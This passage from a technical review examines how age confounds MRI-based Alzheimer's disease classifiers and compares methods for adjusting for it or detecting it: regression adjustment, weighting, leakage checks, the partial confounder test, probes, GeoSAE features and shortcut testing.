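| Age as an input | 81 | 87.3% | 77.0 | 75.4 | 24.4 |
| Adjusted | 75 | 88.2% | 75.3 | 76.3 | 24.4 |

The gains in accuracy are small. Dukart and colleagues' classifier made three fewer errors and Falahati and colleagues' made ten fewer. Dukart and colleagues also repeated their random split 60 times, and average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 83.2%. They call this rise highly significant (p = 0.004), but their test treats the 60 splits as independent when they all reuse the same 159 people.

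Adjusting for age barely changes overall accuracy because most participants are close to the average age, where there is little to correct, but it matters much more at the extremes. By the same rough estimate as before, specificity in Falahati and colleagues' sample rose from 75% to about 96% at age 85 and fell from 97% to 93% at age 70. A breakdown by age is therefore a better test of an age correction than the change in overall accuracy.

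Milder cases were still harder to detect after the age adjustment. Missed patients had an average MMSE of 24.4, against 21.8 for the patients the classifier identified, a gap as large as before. The adjustment removed the age gap but not the MMSE gap, which suggests that the younger patients had not been missed merely because their disease was milder.

Falahati and colleagues also used their classifiers to predict which of 445 people with mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's dementia. Adjusting for age raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.0% after one year of follow-up and, among the ADNI participants, from 66.8% to 70.8% after three years. Among people who stayed stable for a year, 57% of those the adjusted classifier had predicted would progress carried APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, compared with 40% of the rest. Without adjustment, the figures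 were 52% and 42%. Some of the people who were apparently misclassified may therefore have had Alzheimer's disease that had not yet caused dementia. If so, the adjusted score tracks the disease more closely than its accuracy suggests.

MRI measurements still allow a reasonably accurate diagnosis after the effects of normal ageing are removed. Wolz, Julkunen and colleagues (2011), in *Multi-Method Analysis of MRI Images in Early Diagnostics of Alzheimer's Disease*, used data from controls to adjust measurements from 834 ADNI participants for age and sex. Adjusted hippocampal volume alone distinguished patients from controls with 81% accuracy, and a combination of four types of measurement reached 89%.

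### Why the slope comes from controls

A smaller hippocampus at an older age mostly reflects ageing in controls but reflects both ageing and disease in patients, so an age slope fitted to everyone can remove some of the disease's effect. The loss is greatest when patients are older than controls. If the patients in the earlier example with invented volumes were on average nine years older than an equal number of controls, and ages had a standard deviation of 7 years in each group, a line fitted to everyone would fall by about 0.095 cm³ per year, nearly twice the true rate of 0.05. Adjusting with the true rate would leave a difference of 1.4 cm³ between the groups' average volumes, which is the full effect of the disease, while adjusting with the steeper slope would leave only 1.0 cm³.

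Equal average ages don't fully solve this, because the disease looks different in younger and older patients. Dukart and colleagues compared their 25 youngest, 25 middle and 25 oldest patients, who had similar cognitive scores, with the same controls, voxel by voxel. Without adjusting for age, they found no significant atrophy in the youngest group, who averaged 69 years, and widespread atrophy in the oldest, who averaged 82. After adjustment, the youngest patients had the most extensive atrophy, and the oldest had it mainly in the right hippocampus and the tip of the temporal lobe. Comparisons with controls of the same age gave similar results. Dukart and colleagues suggest that an older brain needs less additional damage to produce the same impairment. If so, an age slope fitted to patients would mix the effect of ageing with this difference in disease damage.

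### Matching, weighting and using age as an input

Matching people by age doesn't remove the effects of ageing from the images, which is why Dukart and colleagues needed adjustment even in a matched sample. Matching also discards people, which is a problem when scans are scarce. Researchers can combine the two methods, as Aksu, Miller and colleagues (2011) did in *An MRI-Derived Definition of MCI-to-AD Conversion*. They paired each training scan with one from the other group, taken from a person whose age at the scan was within a year, and also adjusted the measurements using a line fitted to controls.

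Weighting is an alternative to discarding people. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, multiplied each training example's contribution to the loss by

weight = share of such people in the target population / share of such people in the sample

where "such people" have the same label and the same value of the confounder. If 60-year-old controls are twice as common in a sample as in the population the classifier is meant for, each of them counts half.

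A third option is to give the classifier the person's age. Aksu and colleagues say that for a linear support vector machine this is essentially equivalent to adjustment. The algebra shows when that is true. If **b** is the list of slopes, the score from adjusted measurements is

w · (x − **b** × age) = w · x − (w · **b**) × age

This is a linear model with age as an input, except that the controls' slopes fix the weight on age. If the weight is instead learned in training, it takes whatever value best predicts the labels. In an age-matched cohort, that value mostly corrects for normal shrinkage. If the patients are older than the controls, age itself also predicts disease, which pushes the weight in the opposite direction. The classifier may then correct little for normal shrinkage, or even rate an older person as more likely to have the disease than a younger person with the same measurements.

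None of these methods guarantees better predictions. Rao and colleagues trained models on samples in which a confounder was linked to the target, then tested them on people in whom the two were not linked. The models predicted MMSE from ADNI scans in one experiment, with sex as the confounder, and age in the other, with scanning site as the confounder. Across the two experiments, neither adjustment nor weighting was more accurate than ignoring the confounder, and using it as an input was less accurate. They did not test age as a confounder. They fitted the adjustment on everyone because they did not want to assume how the confounder's effect on the image changes with the target.

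Matching can also be limited to the test set. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that repeatedly removes four people at a time from the whole dataset. People with over-represented combinations of age and label are more likely to be removed, and the process continues until age and label are nearly independent among those who remain. The remaining people form the test set, and those removed can be used for training. Age can't help with classification in such a test set, so accuracy above chance must come from something else in the image. If age and diagnosis are very closely linked, however, repeated runs keep selecting the same few people for the test set and so add little.

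### Where a straight line goes wrong

Both Dukart and colleagues and Falahati and colleagues chose a straight line because an earlier study of 465 healthy adults had found that total grey matter declined linearly, but individual structures may not. If the hippocampus shrinks faster in old age, a straight line is too high at both ends of the age range, so the oldest and youngest controls will both look atrophied after adjustment. In a dataset like OASIS-1, with controls as young as 18, a single line would fall too slowly after age 60 and leave much of the effect of age in older people's measurements. A curve can fit better, but Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that a very flexible one also fits chance variation and may remove real signs of disease.

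The opposite error, overcorrection, can affect older patients. After Falahati and colleagues adjusted for age, patients' hippocampal volume no longer fell with age but rose slightly, so the oldest patients looked healthier than younger ones. They cite evidence that atrophy speeds up with age in healthy people but slows down in patients. Adjusting with a slope from controls would then overestimate how much normal shrinkage older patients have had. The patients the adjusted model missed were slightly older than those it identified (76.3 against 75.5 years), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

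Undetected disease among controls has a similar effect. Silent Alzheimer's pathology is more common at older ages, so it makes the controls' slope steeper than normal ageing would, and the adjustment then attributes too much of older patients' atrophy to ageing. Aksu and colleagues reduced this risk by using only controls who had a CDR of 0 at every visit. This excludes people who declined during the study but not those whose symptoms would have started later, whom only a biomarker test can identify.

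The line is also least reliable where the adjustment is largest. If ages were normally distributed, about 12 of Dukart and colleagues' 80 patients were younger than 66 or older than 86, but only about 3 of their 79 controls were. With so few controls at the extremes, the adjustment there depends on a slope estimated mostly from people near the average age. If that slope were off by one standard error, the adjusted measurement for someone 15 years from the average age would be off by about a third of the normal variation between people. Dukart and colleagues therefore call for a control group large enough to give a robust estimate. For people outside the controls' age range, the adjustment is an extrapolation.

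Finally, the slope should come only from controls in the training data. If researchers fit it before splitting the data, the test controls influence their own adjustment and the test is no longer independent. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* examined this problem when predicting sex from brain activity, and found that fitting the correction within the training data gave a better estimate of performance on new people than fitting it on everyone. The effect on an age adjustment is likely to be small, because it fits only two numbers per measurement from hundreds of controls. Dukart and colleagues used all the controls in their main analysis, but also ran a stricter version in which each half of the controls supplied the slopes for the other half. In that version, the adjustment raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%, about the same gain as in the main analysis.

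### When removing a confounder leaks it back in

Higher accuracy after adjustment does not prove that the adjustment worked. The adjustment may have uncovered signs of disease that ageing had masked, as Dukart and colleagues believe, or it may have added information about the confounder. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that linear adjustment can add such information when researchers combine it with a nonlinear classifier.

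They demonstrated it with a deliberately extreme case, using the label itself as the confounder. The task was to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account. Removing the label's linear effect from the data should have made prediction harder, but the AUC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. They then shuffled each feature between customers, which destroyed all its information. The tree's AUC was at chance (0.48) without adjustment but 0.99 with it, an increase that could only have come from the adjustment.

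One cause of leakage is limited precision. Suppose a radiologist rates atrophy in whole numbers from 0 to 4, and the ratings of controls rise by 0.03 per year. Adjusted to age 75, a rating of 2 becomes 2.03 for a 74-year-old and 1.97 for a 76-year-old. A decision tree can recover each person's age from the decimals, even though the adjustment has removed the linear trend. Skewed measurements can also cause leakage, because subtracting an average from a skewed distribution can move the groups apart. The risk grows with the number of features. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear classifiers, so leakage is unlikely to explain the gains in the two Alzheimer's studies.

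Fitting the adjustment only to controls does not prevent leakage. Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 speech features to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from controls. Removing the effects of age, sex, education and depression, with slopes fitted only to the controls, raised a random forest's AUC from 0.71 to 0.83. When the features were shuffled, the same adjustment raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79, so most of the apparent performance could have come from leakage, mainly through the depression score, which was strongly related to the diagnosis.

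Shuffled features contain no information about the diagnosis except what comes from the confounder, so leaked age can predict the diagnosis no better than age itself does. Leaked age is therefore little help to a classifier in a cohort like ADNI, where age has an AUC of 0.52, or about 0.59 if the classifier also uses the wider spread of patients' ages. In the full OASIS-1 sample, where age has an AUC of 0.85, a nonlinear classifier trained on adjusted measurements could score very well without detecting any sign of disease.

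Researchers can check for leakage by shuffling each brain measurement between people, repeating the adjustment and training the classifier again. Performance above chance points to leakage. A result at chance is evidence against leakage but doesn't rule it out, because in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations shuffling also destroyed the conditions that caused the leak. A rise in accuracy after adjustment is a reason to run the check. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing the effects of sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage. The risk of leakage is also a reason not to adjust for every available variable. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, recommend measuring how much bias each variable causes before deciding whether to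 adjust for it.

### The partial confounder test

Comparing errors across ages uses only the misclassified people, and there may be just a few dozen of them. A more sensitive test uses everyone's score and checks whether scores depend on age among people with the same diagnosis. Correlating scores with age across the whole sample would be misleading if patients are older than controls. Even a perfect classifier would then give older people higher scores on average, because more of them have the disease.

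Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, turned this question into a significance test, the partial confounder test. Its null hypothesis is that score and age are independent once the label is fixed:

P(score, age | label) = P(score | label) × P(age | label)

The test needs each person's classifier score, true label and age. It models how age depends on the label, then makes shuffled copies of the ages (1,000 by default) by repeatedly swapping the ages of two people. Swaps that fit the modelled relationship are more likely to be accepted, so the shuffled ages stay linked to the label but lose any further link to the score. With only two labels, patient and control, shuffling the ages within each group has the same effect. The test then computes R², the share of variation that two quantities have in common, between the scores and the real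 ages and between the scores and each shuffled copy. The p-value is the proportion of copies whose R² is at least as high as the R² for the real ages.

A small p-value means that the scores depend on age more than the diagnosis explains. The test doesn't require retraining, so researchers can apply it to any finished classifier, before and after a correction. In simulations with 1,000 people, Spisak found that the test nearly always detected a confounder that explained 4% of the variation in the scores. With 100 people, it detected the confounder in 75–98% of cases when the confounder explained 12% of the variation. A non-significant result from a small test set is therefore weak evidence that age has no influence.

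In one of Spisak's own examples, none of which concerned Alzheimer's, models predicted autism from the brain activity of 866 people at many sites. ComBat, a widely used method for removing site differences, reduced the models' dependence on site, but the test still detected some dependence (p = 0.009). Ordinary regression left no detectable dependence.

Spisak also describes a full confounder test, which swaps the roles of age and label. Its null hypothesis is that the scores have no relationship to the label once age is fixed, so a small p-value is desirable in this test. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of brain scans from the UK Biobank, used both tests. A classifier can easily get a small p-value on both, which would mean that it detects something other than age but also depends on age.

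The partial test is harder to interpret in Alzheimer's disease because the label only separates patients from controls, and within each group age may be related to real differences in disease. Older controls are more likely to have silent pathology, and patients of different ages have different amounts of atrophy. A significant result therefore shows that scores vary with age within a diagnosis, but not that the classifier mistakes ageing for disease. The test can also miss a problem if an overcorrected classifier gives lower scores to older patients and higher scores to older controls, because the two trends could cancel out in a single R². Plotting score against age separately for patients and controls would show both trends.

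### Balanced groups can still have unequal errors

Researchers should also break down errors by characteristics other than age, such as sex. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, tested whether balanced training data lead to equal performance for both sexes. They divided ADNI participants by diagnosis and into five-year age bands, then dropped people at random until each group had as many women as men. This left 306 controls and 126 patients. The women and men had nearly identical ages, but patients were still almost two years older than controls. The researchers split the data by person in ten different ways and trained a convolutional network five times on each split.

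| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

Klingenberg and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.000002 for the gap in balanced accuracy, but they calculated it as if the 50 trained networks were independent, even though the networks shared most of their training and test subjects. Counting each of the 432 people once gives the 8.5-point gap a margin of error of about 8 points. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

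Disease severity doesn't explain the difference, since women and men had similar MMSE and CDR scores. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest that atrophy varies more among men, or that healthy men may tolerate more Alzheimer's pathology without symptoms, which would make male controls look more like patients. They did not report results by age band, so it is unclear whether errors also varied with age.

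Men had lower sensitivity, lower specificity and a lower AUC than women, so subtracting the average difference between men's and women's brains would probably not close the gap. That adjustment or a separate threshold could correct scores that were only shifted upward in one group, but such a shift would raise sensitivity and lower specificity in that group.

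## Test whether the network uses demographic information or only stores it

The partial confounder test can show that a classifier's scores depend on age among people with the same diagnosis, but not what the network has learned. To investigate that, researchers can examine the numbers that the network computes between the scan and the diagnosis. Age and sex are usually easy to recover from these numbers, but this doesn't show that they affect the network's diagnosis, because its final step may ignore them.

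Suppose a network reduces each scan to two numbers: h₁, which rises with the damage that Alzheimer's causes, and h₂, which rises with age. Its final step could combine them in either of these ways:

score A = 2h₁

score B = 2h₁ + h₂

h₁ and h₂ contain the same information about a person's age in both cases. But suppose h₂ is 1 at age 70 and 3 at age 90. Score A is then the same for a healthy 70-year-old and a healthy 90-year-old, while score B is two points higher for the 90-year-old, as much as one unit of damage would add.

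Real networks can contain unused information too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, notes that a layer may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. For example, if an early layer of an Alzheimer's classifier responds to the width of the ventricles, its activity will contain some information about age whether or not the final layer uses it.

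### What a probe measures

A probe is a small model that predicts a property, such as age or sex, from a network's internal activity. Researchers freeze the network, run scans through it, record one layer's activity and train the probe on data from some of the people scanned. If the probe also predicts the property accurately for the others, that layer contains information about the property in an easily extracted form.

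Probes can usually recover demographic information from a network's representations of brain scans. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five pretrained networks, none of which had been trained to identify sex. A random forest could still predict sex from their outputs, with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 to 0.91 on OASIS-2 and 0.69 to 0.95 on MIRIAD, another Alzheimer's dataset. No person's scans were in both the training and test data.

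*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a flexible probe can succeed by learning the task itself instead of finding something the network had already worked out. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, reasoning that these are more likely to find features the network itself uses (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). But a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent (*Representation in large language models*, 2025).

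A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property. For example, in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the volume inside people's skulls from scanner settings alone, and it explained 74% of the variation. They attribute this to the settings differing between groups of people.

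The same problem affects age probes in Alzheimer's research. If patients are older than controls, a probe can predict age partly by detecting the disease. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoided this by training and testing their probe on healthy people only.

### Age and sex show mainly in the anatomy

Avci and colleagues also investigated which aspects of a scan reveal age, sex and race. They used existing software to split each scan into an image that keeps the anatomy but suppresses scanner-dependent contrast, and a list of 512 numbers that describes the contrast. They trained separate models on the full scans, the anatomical images and the contrast numbers.

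The table gives the average error for age and the balanced accuracy for sex. The "guessing" column for age assumes that ages roughly follow a bell curve and that every guess is the cohort's average age. OASIS-3 is a later collection in the OASIS series.

| | Guessing | Full scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, ADNI | 5.8 years | 4.5 years | 4.4 years | 5.6 years |
| Age, OASIS-3 | 7.3 years | 5.2 years | 5.5 years | 6.3 years |
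| Sex, ADNI | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Sex, OASIS-3 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Anatomy predicts age nearly as well as the full scan does. In ADNI, contrast barely predicts age, with an error only 0.2 years lower than guessing. Anatomy also predicts age across cohorts. A model trained on the anatomy in OASIS-3 estimated ages in ADNI with an average error of 5.5 years, while the contrast model's error was 8.7 years, worse than guessing ADNI's average age for everyone.

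The separation was imperfect, since a probe could still identify which of 15 groups of scanners and settings an anatomical image came from with a balanced accuracy of 42.5% (chance is 6.7%). Even so, the results suggest that matching brightness and contrast between scanners will leave age readable. Removing the age information would mean altering the anatomy, which also contains the signs of Alzheimer's.

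### GeoSAE: naming a network's features after removing age

A probe can show that a layer contains information about age, but it doesn't separate the layer's activity into parts a person could name. Nerrise and colleagues attempted this separation for BrainIAC, whose layers each summarise a scan in 768 numbers. Each number may mix several things, such as age, sex and atrophy. Their method, GeoSAE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the 768 numbers as a combination of a few features from a longer list.

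The encoder computes a value for each of 1,536 possible features, keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers from those 16 values. Because so few features can be active at once, each is pushed to represent something distinct. In practice most features are never active for any scan. An ordinary sparse autoencoder had only 23 working features, so Nerrise and colleagues added a penalty:

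loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖²

Here h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The values aᵢ and aⱼ are the feature values of two scans before the top 16 are selected, and wᵢⱼ is larger for scans that BrainIAC represents similarly. The penalty pushes similar scans towards similar feature values and also adjusts features that are not currently active. With the penalty, 161 features worked.

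To name the features, Nerrise and colleagues trained the autoencoder on ADNI and calculated each feature's partial correlation with diagnosis, sex, the APOE ε4 gene variant and other illnesses, using people's ranks instead of their raw values. The formula is the same one that removed age from the correlation with MMSE, with diagnosis in place of MMSE. If a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with age, and diagnosis has a correlation of 0.3 with age, then a correlation of 0.18 between the feature and diagnosis would fall to zero after adjustment, because age explains all of it. A correlation of 0.30 would fall to 0.16.

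The researchers named each feature after the variable with which it had the strongest significant partial correlation. Before adjustment, every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis, so none would have counted as a feature of Alzheimer's. The adjusted correlations with diagnosis were similar when the researchers applied the same autoencoder to AIBL (r = 0.89 across features).

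### What GeoSAE's prediction results mean

Nerrise and colleagues then predicted which of 926 ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's dementia. In all, 343 did. The researchers used the 16 most frequently active features from the ninth of BrainIAC's twelve layers, and compared them with other inputs:

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and APOE ε4 | 0.643 |
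| All 768 numbers | 0.687 or 0.732 |
| Scan, with a 3D network trained from scratch | 0.729 |
| 16 numbers from principal component analysis, a standard compression method | 0.734 |
| 16 GeoSAE features | 0.746 |

The paper reports an AUC for the 768 numbers of 0.732 in the introduction but 0.687 in the results, so GeoSAE's advantage is either 0.014 or 0.059. With 926 people, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the ranking of the image-based methods is uncertain. GeoSAE's advantage over age, sex and APOE ε4 is much larger, which suggests that its features contain information beyond those three variables.

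This doesn't show that the prediction is independent of age, because the partial correlations affect only the features' names. The classifier still received the features with any information about age in them. Of the 16 features, 5 have names related to Alzheimer's, 6 to sex and 5 to genetics. A model with only the Alzheimer's features reached an AUC of 0.720, but removing those features lowered the AUC by just 0.017. Nerrise and colleagues call them necessary for the prediction, though the small drop suggests that the other features carry much of the same information.

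Removing features comes closer to testing whether the network uses them than correlating them with age does, but the paper doesn't report the effect of removing features that track age. The timing of the scans is also a concern, because Nerrise and colleagues used each person's latest available scan and don't say whether they excluded scans made after a dementia diagnosis. If they included such scans, some of the "predictions" are for people who already had dementia.

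### Change the link between age and diagnosis

To find out whether a classifier uses age, researchers can test it on people among whom age no longer predicts the diagnosis, or predicts it the wrong way round. Suppose that 80% of the patients in the training data are old and 80% of the controls are young, and that the test sets contain equal numbers of patients and controls. The rule "old means ill" would have these accuracies:

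| Test set | Old patients | Old controls | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed | 20% | 80% | 20% |

A real classifier will probably use signs of disease as well. Its accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the share of people who fit the link in the training data, a is the accuracy among them and c is the accuracy among everyone else. If a classifier is right for 90% of old patients and young controls but only 60% of young patients and old controls, it will score 84% on the first test set, 75% on the balanced one and 66% on the reversed one, a drop that testing on the first set alone would miss.

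A drop in performance is harder to interpret when the variable is age, because old controls and young patients are hard to classify even if the training data contained no link between age and diagnosis. Researchers should therefore train a second classifier on balanced data and test both on the same reversed set. If the two training sets are similar in size and quality, the link in the first classifier's training data can explain how much worse it performs than the second.

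Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, ran all three tests on brain MRI, though not for Alzheimer's. Their network classified healthy-cohort participants as under 51 or over 57 from a single slice. To make sex and scan source possible shortcuts for predicting age, they selected the training data so that 90% of each age group was of one sex and 90% came from one of two large population studies. The network was right for 96.3% of people when the test data had the same links between age and the shortcuts, 70.2% when the data were balanced, and 27.2%, worse than guessing, when the links were reversed.

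Leaving age out of a model's inputs is a much weaker check. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) describes an Alzheimer's classifier that uses a series of scans from each person and remained accurate without their ages as an input. The paper presents this, along with its results in other cohorts, as evidence that the model doesn't mainly rely on age as a shortcut. But the scans still contain information about age, so this test shows only that the classifier doesn't need age as a separate input.

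### Reversing the link for sex and race

The experiment by Achara and colleagues on sex and race, described earlier, was a reversal of this kind for Alzheimer's classifiers. They used a convolutional network, ResNet50, and a transformer, SwinTransformer.

Both networks recognised sex equally well in ADNI, OASIS-3 and the Human Connectome Project, a study of healthy young adults. For race, the F1 scores in ADNI were 0.98 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black participants, of whom the test set had only 17. The other two datasets had more Black participants, for whom the F1 scores were 0.84 to 0.93.

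For the diagnostic classifiers, the researchers made two training sets in which diagnosis was linked to sex and one in which it was linked to race. They also trained baseline classifiers on data in which each sex or race had a similar share in training and testing. The biased classifiers' scores fell more for patients than for controls. Accuracy generally rose for combinations of diagnosis and sex that were common in the biased training data and fell for rare ones, as expected if the classifiers used sex as a shortcut. Scores dropped less for race, probably because there were too few Black participants to create an imbalance as severe as the one for sex.

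To see whether the biased classifiers used the same parts of the brain as networks trained to recognise sex or race, Achara and colleagues turned to heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. They ranked brain regions by importance for three networks: the biased classifier, the baseline classifier and the one that recognised the attribute. They then subtracted the baseline's ranks from the other two sets and correlated the differences:

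| Biased training data | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first version | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second version | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These correlations look stronger than they are. Subtracting the same baseline from both sets of ranks makes the differences resemble each other even if the original rankings have nothing in common. If all three rankings were unrelated and equally variable, with variance v, the expected correlation would be:

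v / √(2v × 2v) = 0.5

By that standard, 0.85 is high, but 0.59 is close to what unrelated rankings would give. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to allow for the shared baseline. The result was significant with both networks for the first sex dataset, with neither for the second, and only with SwinTransformer for race. The race result is hard to interpret because the correlation was just 0.08.

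The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence than the heatmaps. But it doesn't show whether a classifier would use age in the same way, because the researchers used age only to give the training and test sets similar shares of younger and older people.

### OSCAR and the failure of the probe

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) extends the group's work with a method called OSCAR. OSCAR compares the same three types of network, but it uses regression to remove from the other two rankings whatever the baseline can predict, rather than subtracting the baseline's ranks. It then correlates what remains. Using regression avoids the built-in correlation of 0.5.

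The ADNI experiment used an almost complete link between sex and diagnosis. The biased classifier's training data came from these people:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 174 | 4 |
| Alzheimer's patients | 2 | 140 |

Diagnosing Alzheimer's in every man and no woman would be right for 314 of these 320 people, or 98%, but for only half of the people in a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each diagnostic group. On such a test set, the biased classifier was less accurate for its worst combination of sex and diagnosis than a classifier trained on more balanced data. OSCAR gave a correlation of 0.89 between the regions important to the biased classifier and those important to a network that recognised sex.

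Achara and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict sex from each classifier's last layer before the output. The probe's AUC was 0.793 for the biased classifier and 0.756 for the more balanced one. The two classifiers contained similar amounts of information about sex, but their errors were distributed differently, so the probe alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

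The researchers also removed the direction that represents sex from the biased classifiers' features, and performance did not change. The classifiers may still have used sex, because a network can represent the same information in several directions. Removing what a linear probe finds therefore can't replace testing on people in whom the link between sex and diagnosis is different.

OSCAR depends on the quality of the heatmaps and needs a reasonably balanced baseline, which was hard to build from ADNI because some groups had few people. It also works only with attributes that divide people into two groups. Researchers could apply it to age by comparing old with young participants, but Achara and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work.

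### Shortcut testing

Reversing the link shows whether a classifier can learn a shortcut from deliberately biased data, but not whether one trained on an ordinary cohort has done so. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, test for this by changing the network instead of the test set. If a classifier's errors vary with age because it uses age, they should vary less when the network contains less information about age.

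Brown and colleagues trained chest X-ray networks with two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for age, which share all the earlier layers. Training corrects the shared layers using the errors from both outputs, and they multiplied the corrections from the age output by a factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers represent age more strongly, a negative factor pushes them to remove age information, and zero gives an ordinary classifier. The researchers trained 125 networks, five with each of 25 factors.

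They measured two things in every network. The first was how well a linear probe could predict age from the shared layers. For ordinary classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs, the probe's average error was 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, so these classifiers contained some of the available information about age but far from all of it.

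The second measurement, called separation, was how much the classifier's errors varied with age. Brown and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to people with the condition and another to people without it, each predicting from age whether the classifier would give a positive result. Separation is the average size of the two slopes:

separation = (|slope with the condition| + |slope without it|) / 2

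A separation of zero means that neither sensitivity nor specificity rises or falls steadily with age. For a separation of s, the odds of a positive result change by a factor of e^(10s) over ten years, so a separation of 0.02 means the odds change by about 22%.

Finally, Brown and colleagues correlated the two measurements across the networks. They did this for the original training data, for a version in which they had widened the age gap between people with and without the condition, and for a version in which they had removed the gap.

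| Training data | Age gap | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Wider gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 | Below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A negative correlation means that errors varied less with age when age was harder to predict from the network, which is the sign of a shortcut. The correlation was negative in the original data, although the age gap was only three years, and it was much stronger when the gap was wider.

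Brown and colleagues also compared networks from which the probe could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The odds of a positive result changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained with the wider gap. Both groups stored similar amounts of information about age, but only the second group's errors depended heavily on it.

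A classifier can make more errors in one group than another without using a shortcut. In the data for a classifier of skin conditions, people with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The network represented age strongly and missed more cases of acne in older people, but reducing the information about age had no clear effect on these errors (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest that the condition may look different in older people, or that the labels may be less reliable. The same could happen with Alzheimer's, since the pattern of atrophy also varies with age.

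The test shows whether there is a shortcut but not how large its effect is, and it works only if the factors produce networks that vary widely in how much age information they contain. It must also exclude networks that have become poor at the diagnosis, because their errors are weak evidence about the original classifier.

### Has anyone tested age on Alzheimer's scans?

No one appears to have published a shortcut test of an Alzheimer's MRI classifier. Such tests are still usually run on chest X-rays. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure of separation to chest X-rays. Ordinary networks' odds of a positive result changed by about 32% per decade of age for an enlarged heart and 18% for fluid around the lungs.

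Alzheimer's classifiers make age-dependent errors that a shortcut test could help to explain. *A4-MR* (2026) tested classifiers built on frozen, pretrained networks in ADNI. Its own model had almost the same AUC for people under 70, in their seventies and over 80 (0.889, 0.888 and 0.899). But for every model, a single threshold worked better at some ages than at others, so the paper recommends adjusting the scores for age. This pattern would appear if ageing raised the scores of patients and controls alike. A shortcut could cause that shift, but so could ordinary age-related shrinkage in the regions that the disease damages.

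In *Adversarial Counterfactual Augmentation*, Xia, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) ran the closest thing to a reversed-age experiment. They trained a convolutional network on slices from ADNI scans of people aged 60 to 90. When the training data included patients and controls of all these ages, the network classified 88.4% of test slices correctly. When they trained it only on patients aged 60 to 75 and controls aged 75 to 90, accuracy fell to 67.0% on test data that still included both diagnoses at all ages.

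The results by group show where the errors were. Xia and colleagues reported the first network's accuracy by decade, so the third column gives the range across the decades each group spans.

| Test group | In the biased training data? | Trained on all ages | Trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | Yes | 93–94% | 95.1% |
| Older controls | Yes | 71–92% | 81.6% |
| Younger controls | No | 85–92% | 40.9% |
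| Older patients | No | 94–97% | 45.7% |

The biased network did about as well as the first one on the groups that fitted its training data, but it misclassified most slices from the other two, younger controls and older patients. On a test set with equal numbers of only these two groups, its accuracy would be about 43%, worse than guessing. The groups aren't inherently hard to classify, because the first network did well on both. The biased training set was half the size, but a shortage of data should have lowered accuracy on all four groups. The biased network must therefore have learned to use signs of age.

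This is good evidence that an Alzheimer's classifier can learn age as a shortcut, but the conditions were extreme. The training data had no younger controls or older patients, whereas the ages of patients and controls overlap widely in real cohorts. The patients were also younger than the controls, which is unusual. In most cohorts with an age gap, the patients are older, so ageing and disease both shrink their brains, and a network could use age without learning anything that conflicts with the signs of disease. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the 9,600 test slices came from only 160 scans.

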